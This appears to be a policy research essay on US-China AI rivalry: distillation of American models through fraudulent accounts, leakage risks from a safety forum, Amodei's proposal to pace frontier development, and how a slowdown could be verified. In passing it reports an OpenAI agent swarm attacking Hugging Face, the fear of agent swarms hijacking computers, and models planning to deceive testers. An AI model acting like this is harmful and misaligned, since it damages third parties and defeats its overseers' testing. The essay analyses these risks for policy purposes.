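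The American government supports the American companies. In April the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged Moonshot had distilled 18 American models and that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

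Restricting who can use a model seems to protect it better than restricting who can join a safety body. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Strong safeguards also helped. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. If that is right, Zhipu copied some of the hacking ability that led it to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

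### The replies from China

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

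Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, gave a fuller reply to Anthropic's distillation claims. He told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" and that companies across the industry use distillation to make smaller models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted him in June, before Anthropic accused SenseTime.

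Tian is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic distils its own models to make cheaper versions, and the American agencies accept that the practice can be legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. But this does not answer the accusation that the companies used false accounts to copy a competitor's model against its terms.

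Most of the evidence for the false accounts comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the findings to argue for the chip controls it already favoured. But other companies corroborated some of its February attributions, and the American agencies named five of the seven companies it has accused this year. Large-scale copying almost certainly took place, though the exact totals and each company's share are less certain.

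Some Chinese developers may have avoided distilling rivals' models. In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not named in Anthropic's accusations or the agencies' advisory.

### How much distillation helps

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Independent estimates attribute less of the progress to this. The most careful estimate is in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

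Some of Epoch AI's evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model by training smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and the distilled models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 92.8%. On graduate-level science questions, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill almost completely, but smaller models gain less of the original model's broader knowledge.

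Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a developer's computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. If it made each chip four times as useful, for example, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to two and a half times. Distillation alone does not provide strong reasoning across many kinds of task, so developers would still need to train their models by trial and error to get it.

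Others think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs is a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers too. A developer that lost access to Claude could use one instead.

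The White House has said that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can outperform the original on some tasks because its developer also trains it in other ways.

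Nobody outside the companies has measured how much Alibaba or DeepSeek gained from distilling Claude. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think that distillation has shortened the American lead somewhat, but not that the lead would be several times longer without it.

Distillation also affects safety directly because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that copying a model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even if the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects.

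### The April 2026 agreement

Copying on this scale gave the American competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a reason to cooperate, and in April 2026 they began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the arrangement. FDD called it an announcement and said the companies would also report publicly on Chinese efforts.

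The companies gain from sharing because the copiers and the resellers they use can move to another company when they lose their accounts. They also replace lost accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group, some of whose accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Antitrust law limits what the companies can tell one another. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for details that could reveal business plans or affect prices. Reports on distillation can contain a lot of customer data, so FDD expects the companies to stay cautious until the government gives clearer advice. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre through which AI companies could share warnings with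 one another and the government. As of February 2026 the administration had no timetable for it.

The agreement has not stopped the copying. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the six weeks to 5 June and 1.6 million a day from May to July. The two periods overlap, and better detection may explain some of the increase. But Alibaba evidently still had access on a huge scale months after the companies began to cooperate.

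Uren doubts that American action will ever have much effect, because the copiers rely on a large grey market that also serves students, professors and hobbyists. Customers in China pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to developers. Uren thinks penalties on particular companies would be more promising. In June, however, the US Commerce Department held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List because the administration did not want to worsen relations with Beijing.

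The Forum could not sensibly admit Alibaba to this work, since Alibaba might learn how to avoid detection. Chinese researchers, many with military links, already publish work on distilling models undetected, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

But the Forum could keep distillation in a separate group and still work with Alibaba on other subjects. It might even agree with Chinese developers on how to test a distilled model for dangerous abilities that its developer did not mean to copy. Such tests would not reveal how Anthropic detects fraudulent accounts.

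The Forum could also require developers to stop unauthorised distillation before they join. American companies could partly check compliance because the traffic passes through their own servers, although a developer could still buy transcripts from a reseller. Alibaba seems unlikely to give up more than a million exchanges a day for a seat in a working group. ByteDance could meet the condition much more easily if its ban is real.

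### Published research and the dual use of safety work

Chinese developers can also learn from American papers, whether or not they are members. Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly knowledge spreads. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. Once competitors know that a method works, they have reason to look for it, even if the inventor explains very little.

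Knowledge also flows out of China. DeepSeek published efficient training methods that better-funded companies can use, so Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas gives companies with less computing power much of an advantage. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from others.

Published research also includes the clearest case in which safety work made models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked mainly on safety, described reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to teach a system a goal that is easy to recognise but hard to write down. A person chooses the better of two outputs, A and B. A separate reward model learns to give every output a score r, so that the probability that the person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where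 σ is the S-shaped curve that CAISI also uses to rate models. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

The method proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT came out later that year, and in 2023 Alibaba described using the same method for Qwen. Alibaba could learn the method without joining a coordination group because OpenAI had published it. If OpenAI had shared it only with a few American companies, exclusion might have delayed Chinese chatbots until someone leaked or rediscovered the method.

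The original researchers probably could not have predicted how useful their method would become. Any group that shares unpublished safety research has the same difficulty, which is greatest for work on making models do what people want, since customers want that too. Automatic grading is a current example. A safety team needs a reliable grader to check a model's behaviour on thousands of tasks, and a training team can use the same grader to improve the model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Zhipu both used Claude as a grader.

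Sharing a definition of an AI incident with Chinese developers would not teach them how to train a better model. For example, the definition might cover any case in which a model gains access to a computer outside its test environment without permission. Incident reports could reveal more. The number of test runs, for example, might show how much computing power a company has. Members could avoid this by giving rates or broad ranges.

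Records of a model's reasoning fall somewhere in between. Safety researchers read them to find out whether a model is planning to deceive its testers, and distillers want them as training data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model. A safety report with 50 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would contain 500,000 tokens, or one eight-thousandth of that, so a Chinese developer would gain very little from training on the transcripts. It might gain more from the report's explanation of which training method had caused the deception. The members would need to check that part most carefully, because it carries what the four-risk framework described earlier calls the risk of helping a rival in particular.

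### What the National Intelligence Law compels

People who worry that a Chinese member's notes would reach the Chinese state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for the necessary help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

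Experts disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law can require. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law moved from defence to offence, because it could require people to help gather intelligence as well as guard against foreign spies. Chinese lawyers acting for Huawei took a narrower view, telling American regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. They could point to Article 8, which says that intelligence work must respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations.

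Donald Clarke of George Washington University argued that the wording of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law hardly matters, because a Chinese company could not rely on the courts to protect it if the state insisted. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks critics read too much into Article 7, but he also considers the state's power over companies a concern regardless of this law. An American company can at least challenge a secret order in court, though it often loses.

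The disagreement matters less to a safety body than it seems, because on either view an intelligence agency could probably get the notes if it asked. But unlike the 48-hour rule on software flaws, the law does not require routine reporting.

The distillation cases suggest that the Chinese state often does not need to compel anyone. CyberScoop reports that the American agencies concluded Beijing tacitly encourages the copying but does not direct it. Developers copy American models to improve their own products. A Chinese company could likewise use what it learned in a safety group for commercial purposes, regardless of what the intelligence law required.

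Beijing's control over these companies also seems looser than the law suggests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek also passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers sent sensitive Chinese government material to an American company to improve their models. An intelligence service that closely supervised them would be unlikely to have allowed this.

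### How much membership would add

Almost all the known leakage happened while Chinese developers were outside the Frontier Model Forum, so exclusion does not prevent it. Whether membership would be harmless is unknown, because the Forum has had no Chinese members who could have leaked its secrets.

Material shared in confidence can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. One careless or defiant recipient can cause such a leak without a hostile state being involved, so every new member of a group increases the risk, wherever the member comes from.

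The added risk depends on what a developer would have learned anyway. Let q be the probability that a Chinese developer would obtain a finding within a year without membership, and m the probability that it would obtain the finding through membership. If the two are independent, membership raises the total probability by m(1 − q). For a testing standard that the Forum intends to publish, q is close to 1, so membership adds almost nothing. For a secret training method with a q of 0.2 and an m of 0.9, membership adds 0.72. (These figures are only for illustration.)

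Membership could also let a Chinese developer start using a method months earlier, even if it would eventually have discovered the method itself. The American lead is probably three to nine months, so giving a Chinese developer a few months' head start would be a serious loss for something as important as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but harmless for an incident definition.

Admitting Chinese developers to the Forum would generally add little leakage if members shared only definitions, published tests and warnings that contain no working methods, but it could add a great deal if they shared unpublished training research or explained how they protect their weights and detect copying. American companies already have commercial reasons to keep most of such research and security details from one another, so the additional loss would probably be smaller than the loss from distillation.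 This is a judgement about likely behaviour, because the Forum doesn't publish what its members exchange.

The Forum could check some of this if it ever admitted a Chinese developer. It could put a different invented phrase in each member's copy of a confidential document, then test whether later models could complete any of the phrases. Anyone can run such a test on an open-weight model. A match would show that the document was in the training data and which member's copy it came from. The test would not detect an engineer who remembered a good idea and used it at work.

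## Restraint with and without Chinese developers

Capability leakage does much of its harm by shortening the American lead, and the length of that lead limits how long American developers could slow down while Chinese developers continued at full speed. This limit began to matter in practice in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all publicly supported slower development.

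### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing much of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

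By "pacing," Amodei means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little from models too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Today's models do both, and he believes studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

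His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
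2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some of these agreements are legally difficult for competitors to make.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

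China limits how far the second step can go. According to Bauschard's critique of the essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei thinks it would then take the risks American companies had avoided and might dominate the democracies militarily. Bauschard agrees that America cannot stop while China continues, but he cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety but also give Beijing more reason to act.

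In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeated that Washington should seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and praised the White House for setting up the incident channel.

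Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would press allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, let Congress review licences for advanced chips, and help the government track where chips go. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei again presents such measures as a way to let America be more cautious at home.

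### How industry, Washington and China answered

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both responded favourably. Altman asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. He also suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

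Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to want a legal speed limit set by someone other than Anthropic, but it doesn't show that a limit would be a mistake.

President Trump dismissed the idea. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Ten days later, on the day of his Washington summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. Other parts of the administration were closer to Amodei. Treasury Secretary Bessent shares Amodei's view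 that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on "super intelligence" has since recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Washington therefore seems willing to let outsiders monitor American developers, but not to let anyone slow them down.

American voters may be more sympathetic to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

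China's foreign ministry called the American discussion fearmongering. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was "self-serving editorializing" by a company trying to keep a vanishing lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and that he does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. People in China also compared the proposal to the chip controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

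These replies reject a slowdown on American terms without rejecting safety work. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on frontier model safety. But Triolo thought any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two countries had not settled basics such as which models to test and how.

### How much time a Western slowdown could buy

Suppose American developers lead by L months, meaning Chinese developers would need L months at the normal pace to match today's American models. The Western developers then slow to a fraction v of their normal speed. Chinese developers make a share f of their progress by copying the leaders, through distillation, published papers or the news that a method works. That share slows with the leaders, and the rest continues as before.

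Chinese speed is then (1 − f) + fv. Subtracting the Western speed v gives the rate at which the gap closes, which simplifies to (1 − f)(1 − v). The gap therefore disappears after

L / ((1 − f)(1 − v)) months.

In each of those months the Western developers fall 1 − v months behind where they would otherwise have been. By the time China catches up, they have delayed their own progress by

L / (1 − f) months.

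The table shows the results when Western developers go at half speed (v = 0.5). Eight months is CAISI's estimate of the lead, and three months is the low end of the likely range at the end of 2026.

| Lead (L) | Share copied (f) | Chinese developers catch up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 3 months | 0 | 6 months | 3 months |
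| 3 months | 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months |

A lower Western speed v closes the gap sooner but does not change how much delay the slowdown has gained by then. In the simplest case, Chinese developers copy nothing, so they reach any given ability eight months after the Americans would have reached it at full speed, whatever the Americans do. Suppose the dangerous swarm that Amodei fears is 12 months of normal progress away. A Chinese developer could build one after 20 months, so a slowdown confined to the West could postpone the danger by eight months at most.

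That is less than the year or two he hopes for. An eight-month lead allows a one-year delay only if Chinese developers get a third of their progress from copying, and a two-year delay only if they get two thirds. Nobody has measured this share. Epoch AI's work on distillation suggests that copying helps a good deal, but it does not show what would happen to Chinese progress if American developers slowed down.

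This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that every Western developer takes part, both sides otherwise progress steadily, and Chinese developers do not respond. Some of these assumptions make the slowdown look better than it would be. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, so f would probably fall. Beijing might also treat the slowdown as an opportunity. If Chinese developers copied nothing and went 25% faster, an eight-month lead would last less than 11 months, and the slowdown would gain only about five months of delay. Few Western governments would let the gap close completely. If they insisted on keeping a three-month lead, L would be five months rather than eight.

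American companies may, however, be further ahead with the models they have not released. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a lead of a few months could also come to mean a much larger difference in ability.

Blocking the copying would help more than slowing down while the copying continued. If half of Chinese progress depended on copying, and American companies could stop all of it, Chinese developers would fall to half speed. Western developers could then also go at half speed indefinitely without losing their lead. In practice, American companies can't stop people reading papers, and Chinese developers could distil open-weight models instead of Claude, so the benefit would be smaller and might not last.

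A Chinese slowdown would have the same effect, even if the copying continued. If both sides went at half speed for two years, they would delay dangerous abilities by a year and the American lead would remain intact. Even partial Chinese restraint would be valuable. If Chinese developers did no copying and agreed to go at three quarters of their normal speed while the West went at half speed, an eight-month lead would last 32 months. That would delay dangerous abilities by 16 months, twice as long as the West could delay them alone.

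The same arithmetic explains some of the suspicion in China. If American and Chinese developers both slowed to half speed, a Chinese developer that is now eight months behind would need 16 months to reach today's American level. Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* and expect Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that leaves China permanently second.

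A limit on capability would treat the two countries more equally than a limit on speed, because both would agree to stop at the same level and Chinese developers could catch up to it. But American companies would then lose their lead by agreement, which is the outcome Amodei most wants to avoid. Washington may see that as surrender, and a deal it could accept may look to Beijing like a way of keeping China behind.

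### Why developers would rather let others hold back

The arithmetic also assumes that Western developers stick together, but each of them would have a reason not to. Economists studying cartels met the same difficulty. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), by Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors, considers an industry in which some firms keep the price high by producing less, while the others sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders do better than the members because they get the high price without cutting production. A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The paper proves that when the number of firms is finite, at least one stable cartel exists, but it need not include most of the industry.

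Scott Barrett applied these conditions to countries that pollute a shared environment in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep to it, so the treaty has to be in each member's own interest. In his model, a treaty can keep many members only when cooperating gains them little more than acting separately would.

AI developers resemble Barrett's countries, since everyone benefits when one developer takes fewer risks but only that developer bears the cost. Suppose there are six developers, four Western and two Chinese. Taking fewer risks costs a developer 3, for example in lost sales, and gives each of the six a safety benefit worth 1. If k developers take fewer risks, each of them gets k − 3 and each of the others gets k.

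| Developers holding back | Each one holding back gets | Each of the others gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | – | 18 |

When the four Western developers hold back, each gets 1 and each of the two Chinese developers gets 4. If only one Chinese developer joined them, it would get 2, and if both joined, they would get 3 each. Both would therefore rather stay out, even if the Western group invited them and they fully shared its fears.

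Chinese participation would still raise the six developers' combined payoff from 12 to 18. The four Western developers would gain 8 between them, more than enough to compensate the two Chinese developers, who would lose 2 between them. If each Western developer contributed 1, each Chinese developer would receive 2. The Western developers would then end up with 2 each instead of 1, and the Chinese developers with 5 each instead of 4. A transfer of just over 1 to each Chinese developer would make joining worthwhile, but it has to reach 2 to stop one from leaving later, because a developer that left the group of six would get 5.

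The incentive could be something other than money. Beijing has asked for looser chip controls, which Amodei and many in Washington refuse to trade for safety. Access to Western customers or help with safety testing would be easier to offer, but probably neither would be valuable enough.

The Western group is also fragile for reasons unrelated to China. If one of its four developers left, that developer would get 3 instead of 1, and the three still holding back would each get 0. In this example, a developer always gains 2 by leaving, however large the group is, because it avoids a loss of 3 and gives up a benefit of 1. This matches the worry that an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company.

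A penalty of more than 2 for leaving would keep the group together. An American law could impose one on American developers, which is a good argument for the legislation in Amodei's second essay over promises among companies. Washington can't fine DeepSeek that way, so Salib and Goldstein think it must be prepared to threaten to restrict trade if China won't agree to a mutual slowdown. In the example, a threatened loss of more than 2 would work as well as a payment of 2, and the Western developers would pay nothing if China gave in. But the example leaves out retaliation. China supplies much of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and could threaten to limit their export in return.

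Members could also threaten to abandon restraint altogether if anyone left, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too. If one of the six left, the other five would each still get 2 if they kept restraining themselves and nothing if they all stopped. A developer thinking of leaving might reasonably guess that the others would carry on without it.

Real developers differ from these six in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. A Chinese developer that stays out also gets to catch up, which gives it a further reason to refuse. But a developer that came to believe its own models might cause a catastrophe could value its own restraint at more than 3, and would then slow down without any agreement. Accidents like the one at OpenAI may persuade developers of this danger, and safety research shared with Chinese developers might do so too. Sharing that research is probably the strongest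 connection between the modest work of safety bodies and the much larger goal of restraint.

The agreement would have to be mainly between governments, since only they could offer chips, threaten trade restrictions or impose fines. Chinese developers could take part without joining the Frontier Model Forum, but their absence from the Forum would matter more when inspectors had to check what they were doing.

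### Checking that a slowdown is real

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that, for Anthropic, a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify "that the others have actually stopped". Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators, who could notice a secret training run or a change in how a company trains its models. Anthropic has begun to work with some.

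It is harder to see who could do this job in China. Beijing is unlikely to let an American organisation work inside DeepSeek, and Washington is just as unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic, where they could learn far more than any working group would tell them. Each government could appoint its own evaluators, but the other would have little reason to believe them. Evaluators from a third country such as Singapore might be more acceptable to both. They would still see valuable secrets, so their reports would probably have to be limited to whether a company was keeping to the agreement.

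Inspectors could also check the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare the records with snapshots from a sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

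Inspectors could check a fairly small sample. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, examining 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one chip from the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the register is complete and nobody has tampered with the snapshots. China's register would need to include smuggled Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's own, and Chinese officials would be reluctant to admit to the smuggled ones.

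Pacing is harder to verify than a complete stop. If two countries agreed to shut down all large training runs, a single run would prove a breach, whereas an agreement to go at half speed would first require inspectors to decide what to measure. Computing power is the easiest quantity to count, but a developer that finds a better algorithm can make faster progress with the same chips. A speed limit on self-improving AI would also require inspectors to distinguish machines running AI research agents from machines serving customers. The same machines may do both, and an inspector who saw only that they were busy could not tell which they were doing.

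Verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the American lead gives some protection against cheating. Suppose both sides promise to go at half speed, but Chinese developers secretly continue at full speed without copying anything, and American inspectors take six months to notice. The lead would shrink by half a month each month, or three months in all. A lead of eight months would fall to five, which would be a setback but not a disaster. A lead of three months would be gone. Anyone who wants the United States to risk an agreement therefore has some reason to support measures that protect its lead.

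China has no lead to fall back on, so Beijing would probably want stricter checks on American companies than Washington needed on Chinese ones. It would be especially interested in the models that American companies train but do not release. Embedded evaluators could examine those models, and if Beijing came to trust their reports, the first step of Amodei's plan would help with the third. But Beijing might well doubt the reports, since American companies would choose and admit the evaluators.

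The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing before there is an agreement to verify. The United States would use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes would build the technical capacity together. The proposals follow a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to make internationally coordinated pacing of AI development possible.

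This seems a sensible use of the dialogue, because verification is one of the safer subjects to share and preparing for it doesn't commit either government to slowing down. Excluding Chinese engineers would defeat much of the purpose, because China will not rely on equipment that only Americans have examined.

### Shenzhen and the November chip rule

Trump became somewhat more open to limits on AI during the autumn, as Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported ten days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. At that meeting, on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC it was good to have at least those, but "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human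 control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result was military. Bessent said that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. This extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It would be very hard to verify, since an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person or a program had ordered it.

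The pledge also puts no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, and both governments could keep every promise they made in Shenzhen while their developers worked at full speed. Bessent described the pledge as having nothing to do with competition, and argued in the same interview that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The summit was useful as a first step towards restraint mainly because the two leaders publicly accepted that some limits are desirable.

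Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions. Chinese companies cannot buy the best American AI chips, but many have rented them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand and used them to train models. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the restrictions will hurt these companies.

The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs came into force on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's computing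 power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much, which is very little for a frontier developer. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips in future.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned data centres in those countries are mostly exempt. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) links the timing to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

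In the earlier arithmetic, such a rule helps Western developers by slowing Chinese ones. Suppose Western developers went at half speed, nobody copied anything, and the rule made Chinese progress a tenth slower (an illustrative figure). An eight-month lead would last 20 months instead of 16, and the delay would be ten months instead of eight. The effect could be much smaller if Chinese developers found other chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. But he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

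The rule could make verification both easier and harder. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, Tang reports, so American officials should learn more about who is training models there. But Chinese developers that lose access to those data centres will do more of their training inside China, where American officials can see much less.

It is also unclear how much such restrictions reduce the chances of an agreement. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so some American officials evidently thought restrictions could hurt those chances. Yet Xi met Trump three days after the announcement and still agreed to the guardrails. This is only weak evidence that Beijing will keep safety talks separate from chip disputes, because the guardrails have not yet required anything of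 China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

Asking Chinese developers to train more slowly would be a much better test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and neither has said he will raise the subject.
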